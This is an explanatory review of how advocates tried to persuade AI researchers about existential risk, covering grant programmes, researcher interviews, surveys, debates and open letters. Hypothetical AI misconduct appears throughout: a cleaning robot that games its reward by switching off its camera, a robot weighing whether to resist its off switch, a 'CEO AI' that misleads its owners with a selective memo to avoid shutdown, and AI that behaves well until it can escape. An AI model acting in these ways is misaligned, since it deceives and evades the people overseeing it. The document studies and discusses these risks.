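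"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and a modest investment in research likewise makes sense if the chance of very capable AI is more than negligible. This is a reasonable argument for a small budget, but it doesn't establish how large the budget should be. Insurers know how often houses burn down, and there is no comparable record for very capable AI.

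Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues strongly disputed.

### Seven million dollars

Funding followed almost immediately. On 15 January 2015, the Cambridge centre CSER announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute (CSER 2015). Most of it would go to technical work, and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and ethics.

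About 300 teams applied for a total of roughly $100 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015). Expert reviewers invited about a quarter of them to submit full proposals. In July, Tegmark's *And the winners are…* (2015) announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years. Musk paid $6 million of this and Open Philanthropy $1.186 million. The average award was a little under $200,000, though Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) put the largest at $1.5 million.

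Open Philanthropy named several of the projects. Three teams, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford, would study how machines can learn what people want by watching them. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Michael Webb of Stanford would study economic effects, and Heather Roff would study human control of weapons. Oxford and Cambridge would found a joint centre for AI policy.

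Some of this work had visible results. Owain Evans, who led one of the projects on learning values, worked with two colleagues on how to infer people's preferences when they make mistakes. For example, someone who sets out for a vegetarian café and gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop may still prefer the café, but a program that assumes people always do what they most want will conclude that they prefer doughnuts. Russell's grant contributed to his group's research on machines that are uncertain about their goals, described below. Paul Christiano's grant supported him while he helped write "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", probably the most influential paper to come out of the programme.

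Bostrom told reporters that the Oxford–Cambridge centre would study the long-term effects of AI and how governments should respond, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The centre's Oxford side was part of his Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. MIRI continued its mathematical research. Burden et al. judged in 2023 that this approach was unlikely to produce results in time if existing deep learning methods could be scaled up to superintelligence fairly easily.

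It is hard to say how much research the grants caused. Some went to mainstream researchers, including Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, who had both been on the 2008–09 panel. But that panel had already recommended work on systems that explain themselves. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have been funded elsewhere. It valued the programme partly for less tangible reasons, such as not discouraging talented people who had written proposals on an unfamiliar subject.

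The programme also missed some of the researchers it most needed. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants thought such small grants hardly justified the long application. Several applicants with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why few projects were on deep learning, which had produced much of the progress that changed researchers' minds.

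### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, who had been on the panel and was now chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, remained unconvinced. In Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars and fill it up in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about that now.

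Ng also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Translation programs had been trained on far more text than any person could read, but they still translated much worse than people did. When the interviewer asked about the next forty years, Ng didn't answer directly. He was more worried about jobs. He made the same comparison a year later in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

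Ng claimed that the danger is distant and that work on it today is useless. The insurance argument answers part of the first claim, since nobody could be confident that powerful AI was centuries away. Russell later answered Ng's comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thought AI research was more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies and universities were spending heavily on making machines more intelligent, so they had a reason to think about what would happen if they succeeded before they did.

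The second claim was a more serious obstacle to recruiting computer scientists. Many people would not spend a career on a problem they could not make progress on, even if they thought it was important, so advocates needed examples of useful work.

### The cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in June 2016. They worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy read the grant applications. Steinhardt had told MIRI two years earlier that he would make the case for the subject by talking about unacceptable software errors, and the paper does much the same. It is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The six thought they could show that the subject was important without discussing superintelligence, which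 they thought could make the discussion vague.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans an office as its main example. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to get a higher numerical reward. The paper describes five things that could go wrong.

**Negative side effects.** The robot may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else in an office that people would like to keep. A more general solution is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. But a robot that tries to keep a room exactly as it found it may also stop other people from moving things. The designer could instead penalise differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing.

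**Reward hacking.** If the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, it can switch off its camera or cover the mess with something it can't see through. One possible defence is a second system that looks for ways the robot could earn a high reward without doing its job.

The problem of **scalable oversight** arises when the robot has to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost telephone. Its owner could judge every item correctly, but then the robot would save little work. The robot therefore has to learn from occasional expert judgements and from clues that are easier to get, such as whether anyone complains, without optimising only for the clues.

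**Safe exploration.** A robot that learns by trial and error should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. It could practise in a simulation, learn from human demonstrations or experiment only where mistakes do little damage.

**Distributional shift** occurs when a system's surroundings differ from those it trained in. Habits that a robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory, so the robot should recognise the change and become more cautious. Instead, learning systems often give wrong answers with high confidence.

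This restated much of Bostrom's worry in terms of ordinary machine learning. The robot with its camera switched off and the machine that counts paperclips forever are both doing what their designers literally asked. But a doctoral student can put the robot in a simple simulated room, try a remedy and publish the result without having to persuade a supervisor that the world may end.

Researchers soon built tests of this kind. Burden et al. describe AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of very simple simulated environments for problems such as side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration. The best learning algorithms of the time did very badly in them. In another test, SafeLife, an agent must do its task without causing unnecessary damage in a world that changes according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Penalizing agents for their impact on the environment reduced side effects in some of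 these tests.

Such penalties may be less helpful for the systems that advocates fear most, because some valuable tasks require large changes to the world, and good changes are hard to distinguish from bad ones. A robot in a simulated office also can't detect that it is being tested, whereas a very capable system might behave well until it has a chance to escape. The paper answered Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do, but it didn't establish whether solving these problems would prevent the catastrophe that had led some people to study them.

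### Letting a person switch it off

In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. Computer scientists could now study the long-term problem in one of their field's leading departments.

Russell's group wanted to change the usual definition of AI, in which a machine has a fixed objective. They proposed that a machine should try to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. In "The Off-Switch Game", Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell applied this idea to the old problem of a machine that resists shutdown.

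Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot can choose among three options:

- If it acts at once, it expects to achieve the average value of U, written E[U].
- If it switches itself off, it achieves 0.
- If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. The robot then expects to achieve E[max(U, 0)].

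Waiting for the person to decide is never worse than acting at once, which is worth U, or switching off, which is worth 0, because waiting is worth whichever of the two is larger. For example, if U is 10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%, acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6 on average, because the person prevents the bad outcome. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the person's decision gives it useful information.

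This avoids the trouble that Soares and colleagues found when they tried to give shutdown a separate score. But it depends on the robot being uncertain about U. A robot that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot may do better to ignore that person. The model also assumes that engineers have built a machine that aims to satisfy the person's preferences, and building one is a large part of the original problem.

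### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", when a system can be extremely good at something without having plans of its own. Burden et al. reply, borrowing an argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, that systems that pursue goals are likely to be more useful for things like trading shares, so companies will want to build them whether or not intelligence requires goals.

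In 2016 Etzioni tried to find out what his colleagues believed. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI sent one question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them answered:

| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Fellows | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
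| 10 to 25 years away | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years away | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years", was annoyed that Etzioni used his answer this way.

Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat, while Bostrom had asked the most-cited AI researchers about one. More than half of those who replied to Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity, though this included outcomes short of extinction. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close.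 They argued that much of the damage from climate change would also come more than 25 years later, and nobody thought that was a reason to ignore it.

They were right that the survey didn't measure how worried the fellows were, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2050 may be calm or terrified about it. But they also stretched the figures when they joked that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable", because expecting something to happen is different from thinking it inevitable. Still, the survey does show that most of the fellows who replied thought superintelligence was possible, which Etzioni's conclusion rather obscured.

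Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. Evidently some senior researchers were still contemptuous of the subject, at least when speaking anonymously. Etzioni apologised for the quotation in his November 2016 response and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, though he still disagreed with them about many of the details.

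### Asilomar again

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held its second large conference, at Asilomar. Its *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Amodei and Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Musk. The conference discussed a list of principles for AI, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported.

Most of the principles were about research culture, ethics and the law, but five were about the longer term. One was that people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become. Another, which went further than the 2015 letter, was that people should plan for AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and reduce them in proportion to their expected impact.

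AI researchers were now endorsing a text that named existential risk, eight years after the panel at the same conference centre had suggested reassuring the public. The institute had chosen whom to invite, so a principle supported by 90% of the participants might have had much less support across the field. The phrase about expected impact also allowed a researcher who thought the probability of extinction was practically zero to support the principle and conclude that almost no effort was needed.

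## Which arguments and messengers persuade researchers?

The conferences and letters of 2015–17 showed that many AI researchers would endorse a carefully worded text, but not whether hearing the case for existential risk changes what a researcher believes. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, went through that case with 97 AI researchers, one at a time.

### Ninety-seven conversations

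Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. About two thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place before ChatGPT existed.

Gates asked researchers what excited and worried them about AI, then described its progress since 2012 and asked whether machines would ever be able to do every human job, including a chief executive's. The argument for danger then considered such a "CEO AI", whose owners tell it to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn these wishes into a precise mathematical objective. The system then notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval, it can send them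 a memo that leaves out awkward facts. Gates asked the researchers whether they thought each step was right, and whether it was dangerous.

In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Shermohammed and Gates (2023) found that 75% said at some point that such AI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of these expected it within 50 years. At some point in the interview, 55 people called the claim about objectives valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both.

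Some objectors thought engineers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch it before anyone used the system. Others thought nobody would write such a dangerous objective in the first place. Some said perfect alignment was unnecessary, since people's goals conflict too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI. Many researchers assumed that companies, governments or society had the problem under control. Most of these objections are about how people will respond to the danger, so an advocate can't answer them just by explaining more carefully why a badly chosen goal is harmful.

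Of the 55 people who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of them said they would first need more knowledge, a specific question or some incentive. Gates concluded in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that researchers wanted projects close to what they already did. This supports the approach of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and of Levine's list for mathematicians.

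In July, Gates emailed 86 of the 97, and 82 replied. Just over half, 42, said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for an hour's conversation with a stranger. But Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. Among those who had called the claim about objectives valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, a lower share than among everyone else. Some people may have come away with a lasting belief that the argument was weak.

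None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment reported doing anything new. The 12 who reported doing something new had either said they were not interested or not answered the question. These numbers are too small to show that interest doesn't predict action, but they are a reason not to count interested researchers as recruits.

There was also no comparison group. Some researchers would have changed their minds between February and July without talking to Gates, because they read the news and talked to colleagues. Gates tended not to ask frustrated or sceptical participants whether they had changed their minds or would work on alignment, which makes the answers to those questions look more favourable. One person classified most of what participants said, and nobody systematically checked the classifications.

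It was hard to predict which researchers a conversation would affect. Those at higher-ranked universities were somewhat more sympathetic to the argument, but Gates looked at many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some could be due to chance. The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their minds.

Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, suspected that the interviewer mattered a lot, and compared the conversations to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are. Gates was friendly, knew the arguments and had a Stanford position, all of which probably helped. Gates also warned young effective altruists not to assume that researchers are as impressionable as they are. Established scientists have worked out their views over many years, and changing those views takes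 a real dialogue.

### What researchers like to read

Conversations are slow, so advocates want something they can send people. Gates's team put 83 of the transcripts on a website, and *AI Risk Discussions website* describes the site as something to forward to technical researchers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns report the results of testing eight existing introductions to AI safety on randomly selected authors from machine learning conferences. About 28 people rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

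The researchers preferred "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems". Next came Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to fellow language researchers. An essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith about power-seeking AI came last, although Gates thought both were excellent and had heard effective altruists praise them. The researchers complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

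Steinhardt's posts say very little about existential risk, so they may not be the best thing for advocates to send everyone. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and go on with their career unaffected, whereas someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the basic arguments for catastrophe. Nobody asked the readers how much they had changed their minds.

The ratings also don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of its author. People may find a claim insightful from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. Another commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to test this. Gates agreed that status was probably important, but doubted that there would be time or money for such a test. The readers probably also knew that one of the talks they were rating was by Gates, who had not yet paid them, though Gates said they were happy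 to criticise it.

Commenters disagreed about whether advocates should use such results. One thought an uncontroversial text could get researchers thinking about alignment and make them more receptive, months later, to the argument about extinction. Another was "pretty scared" by this because the same methods could spread a false belief equally well. The first replied that advocates should say only things they could fully stand behind, and that they would be happy for the other side to approach them in the same way.

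### Unfamiliar ideas

If researchers reject the case for existential risk because they have never properly heard it, advocates mainly need to explain it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well researchers knew the ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and got 111 responses. Two thirds were academics. He asked them about four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, including these:

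| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI pursue the goals people intend | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals giving AI the same reasons to survive and gain power | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
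| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model that makes the smallest error on known examples | 43% |
| Markov random field | A way to represent how variables depend on each other | 41% |

In his survey, 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract of his paper overstates their unfamiliarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with standard terms from their own subject, so it is not very surprising that they didn't know the vocabulary of a smaller field.

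Respondents who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may be due to unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and about 9% of the sample worked on it professionally. The correlations are also modest. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at 0.23 with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

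Knowing the vocabulary may not matter much. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also tried to change people's minds by randomly giving each participant one of four short readings: Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about technology, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the readings had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 for each reading, so Field could easily have missed a small effect, and a large one would have been surprising after less than five minutes of reading.

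*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a clearer result from a one-hour event at Harvard. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. They polled the audience before and after on the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%.

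The people who had heard a little about the subject before changed their answers most. Nine of these 15 gave a higher number afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower number and none gave a higher one. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are very little evidence.

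Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who reported the results. His listeners had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their initial average was far above the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, though that survey didn't ask respondents to assume unimpeded development. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The second poll came right after the event, so we don't know whether the increase lasted.

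### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The worried participants were specialists the institute found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project.

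The sceptics and the worried participants hardly converged in their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

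This wasn't because they misunderstood each other, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual tasks by 2100 was 90%, slightly higher than the worried group's. But the median sceptic thought AI would not replace humans as the main force determining the future until 2450, whereas the median worried participant said 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%, although these figures include outcomes much less severe than extinction.

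The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

The organisers asked both groups for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take a demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one, but the organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Another highly informative crux for both groups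 was whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that messengers matter even to people who have spent weeks on the arguments.

One commenter on the results suggested that the worried group relied on long arguments because predicting a break with the past takes a longer argument than predicting that things will go on as before. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. This is a reasonable worry for advocates, but those records mostly cover predictions a few years ahead, and the organisers were unsure how far to trust them for 2100.

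The organisers had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and people with settled views are probably the hardest to persuade. Opponents also commonly keep their views in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) covers 29 scholars who had worked with their academic opponents on 13 projects about other subjects. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, a quarter reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated. All of these scholars had finished their projects, so the sample leaves out any who quit.

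### Hinton and Bengio

The most famous changes of mind were those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both had signed the mild open letter of 2015, but they became far more worried in 2023.

In May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years or more away, but he gave up that estimate after seeing what large language models could do. He also had a theoretical reason, which was that identical copies of a digital model can each learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, while people can pass on knowledge only slowly, through language. By his own account this argument came out of his research on how brains and computers learn, so he was persuaded partly by an argument he had largely worked out himself.

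Bengio also credited new systems, saying that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that human-level AI could be only 5 to 20 years away. He already knew the argument about control, and in 2019 he had taken part in a public online discussion of instrumental convergence with Russell and Yann LeCun. In 2023 he wrote that researchers find it hard to accept such arguments because doing so means questioning the value of their own work.

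Advocates had presented the argument to Bengio years earlier, and it seems to have had little effect until the technology made it feel urgent. The earlier effort may still have helped, because someone who sees AI suddenly improve also needs a reason to think it could escape control, and Bengio already had one. LeCun saw the same systems and, according to Field, still believes the probability of catastrophe is effectively zero. People are also unreliable at explaining why they changed their minds, and we hear about Hinton and Bengio partly because they changed theirs.

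### Calls, workshops and modest claims

Advocates have since made personal contact with researchers more systematic. Gates founded Arkose, which offered machine learning researchers and engineers individual calls about AI safety and helped them find relevant papers, people and jobs. FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, holds Alignment Workshops where safety specialists meet researchers from universities and companies. Bengio spoke at the New Orleans workshop in December 2023, giving newcomers the kind of messenger that readers in Gates and Burns's test had asked for.

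The number of calls or guests is a poor measure of persuasion, because people who accept an invitation to discuss alignment are probably already interested. When more people are willing to take part than there are places, organisers could measure the effect by choosing participants at random and comparing what those chosen and those not chosen work on a year or two later. A survey at the end of a workshop would mostly show whether people enjoyed it.

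Researchers can also raise the subject with their colleagues. *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk*, a post from late 2019, is by a machine learning researcher who had spent an estimated 100 to 400 hours on such conversations as a master's and doctoral student. The researcher found that colleagues often thought the argument depended on powerful AI arriving soon or improving very suddenly. Many also saw AI takeover as possible but not worth thinking about.

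The researcher advised claiming only that advanced AI increases the risk of extinction by some non-trivial amount, such as 1%, that reducing the risk requires progress on both technical safety and global coordination, and that this is an ethical priority. The researcher emphasised how unpredictable the future is, hardly mentioned any personal estimate of the danger, and reported "good results". The mathematician who reported making about 20 acquaintances worried had been much more forceful, and neither of them had a comparison group.

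About 30 people expressed interest in a session where the researcher presented these claims, and three came. They disliked the phrase "ethical priority" until the researcher compared it to calling climate change an ethical priority. The claim about extinction had the least support, even in this modest form, and a major obstacle was the lack of a plausible, concrete story of how it would happen. One commenter objected that nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. Another replied that a risk of any of these sizes would justify more research when the stakes are so high, but many of the researcher's colleagues had rejected that kind of reasoning.

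## What have open letters by scientists achieved?

Even after eight weeks of argument, both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's project cared whether their peers changed their minds. Open letters are an easy way to show researchers what their peers think.

A researcher may worry about extinction and say nothing, because colleagues might find the idea ridiculous. If those colleagues are also keeping quiet, everyone looks calm and nobody wants to speak first. A public list of respected names can end this, since readers learn that others are worried and know that their colleagues can see the same list. The Center for AI Safety had this in mind in May 2023, when it published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which was about extinction. The organisers wrote that it can be difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of the growing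 number of experts who took those risks seriously.

This works properly only if the signatories believe roughly what readers assume they believe, and often they don't.

### Three physicists and a computer scientist

In the spring of 2014, a Hollywood film about superhuman AI prompted four scientists to write about real AI. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) complained that little serious research on the dangers was being done outside four non-profit institutes. If a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, we would probably do more than promise to leave the lights on. They asked what everyone could do now to improve the odds.

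Stuart Russell was a computer scientist, and Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists. One of their arguments came from physics. No physical law prevents particles from being organised to compute better than those in a human brain, so there is no fundamental limit at the human level.

Physicists are well qualified to make that point, but it shows only that superhuman machines are possible, not when engineers will build them or whether anyone could control them. Hawking's opinion on those questions was worth about as much as that of any other clever person who had read the arguments, and critics said roughly the same the following year.

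The warnings from famous people in this period were also less independent than they looked. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes that the article praised. Scientific American traced the warnings of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to an initiative by Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, another of the four. Three people responding to the same organiser are weaker evidence than three who reach the same conclusion separately, though this doesn't make any of them wrong.

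Nobody has measured whether the article changed any AI researcher's mind. Tegmark probably influenced the profession more by organising than by giving his expert opinion. His institute published the open letter of January 2015 and two of the most widely signed texts that followed.

### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

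The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development gave several reasons, including propaganda, the loss of jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the text after consulting experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Russell. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. By the end of March, the signatories included more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives. The institute didn't say what the professors taught, so we can't tell how many were natural scientists.

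Even the number of signatures is uncertain. The letter leaked early, and some people maliciously added false names. The institute's page later showed 31,810 signatures, although a study two months after publication put the number above 50,000.

The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. But the biologists at Asilomar had stopped their own experiments, whereas hardly any of the 1,500 professors were training giant models themselves. The handful of companies that were did not stop when the professors asked them to.

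*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected the views of people who had signed the letter calling for a pause. Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory from MIT, and got 37 contributions and 21 interviews. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and another, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

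They signed anyway because they wanted people to pay attention. Vardi valued a public statement, backed by people in industry, that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. James Koppel, who worried mainly about extinction, said he would do a lot to convince even one person to take the risks more seriously.

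Most of the others worried about fraud, political manipulation, unemployment and the power of a few companies. But they shared one of the advocates' basic concerns, that nobody understood how these systems worked. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way to build a bridge would not just build one and let the public try it. He also worried that a system given a badly chosen objective would find a solution nobody had foreseen. The argument for existential risk begins with this worry, but a researcher can share it without expecting the rest to follow.

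The study is coursework and has not been peer-reviewed. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and those who had signed with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also don't say how many people held each view. Still, their interviewees approved how they were represented, and there are enough explicit disagreements to show that the signatures are not a count of people who fear extinction. A Wired report quoted by MIT News likewise concluded that "relatively few" signatories saw AI as a looming threat to humanity.

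### Twenty-two words

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety solved part of this problem by publishing a short statement that gave people much less to disagree with. The entire statement is 22 words long, according to Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to place this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

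The 2015 open letter did not use the word "extinction", but the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement was almost entirely about it. The statement did not call for a pause, a law or a research programme, so its signatories could disagree completely about what to do. They could also differ on how likely extinction was, with some putting the chance at 1% and others at 50%.

The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported that hundreds of business leaders and academics had signed the statement. The Center divided the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The first group began with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio and also included Russell, Barto, Peter Norvig and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–09.

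The Center put the climate scientist Alan Robock in the second group, along with Gates and a congressman. This was a sensible way to present a natural scientist's signature, because Robock's work gives him some authority on how societies respond to global dangers but not on whether a neural network will resist its operators.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. They knew the most capable systems better than almost any professor did, but they stood to gain if people thought their products were immensely powerful, so their names would not have reassured readers who already suspected hype.

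Several signatories worked in China, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese and Western scientists have also drafted joint statements at a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Support from scientists in China matters because people who oppose slowing down often say that China would carry on. These scientists can show that the worry exists on both sides, even though they cannot commit their governments.

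### Ng and LeCun

Andrew Ng, who in 2015 had compared the fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, responded to the 22-word statement within about a week. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction" (*Existential Risk?*, Ng 2023). He thought AI was doing a great deal of good in medicine, education and car safety. He cited Chris Manning's view that a large, quiet majority of AI researchers did not share these fears, and other critics' view that the fears distracted from present harms. He also found some merit in the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that new technologies regularly cause moral panics, such as the past fear that elevators would give people brain fever.

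But Ng greatly respected Hinton and Bengio. He wrote that he felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, and he had arranged to speak with people who might explain the danger to him. This is the clearest known case of one of these texts affecting a sceptical colleague as its organisers had hoped. It didn't persuade Ng, but it made him think the question deserved some of his time. He may not be typical. Most sceptics don't write a newsletter, and those who dismissed the text and moved on left no record of their reaction.

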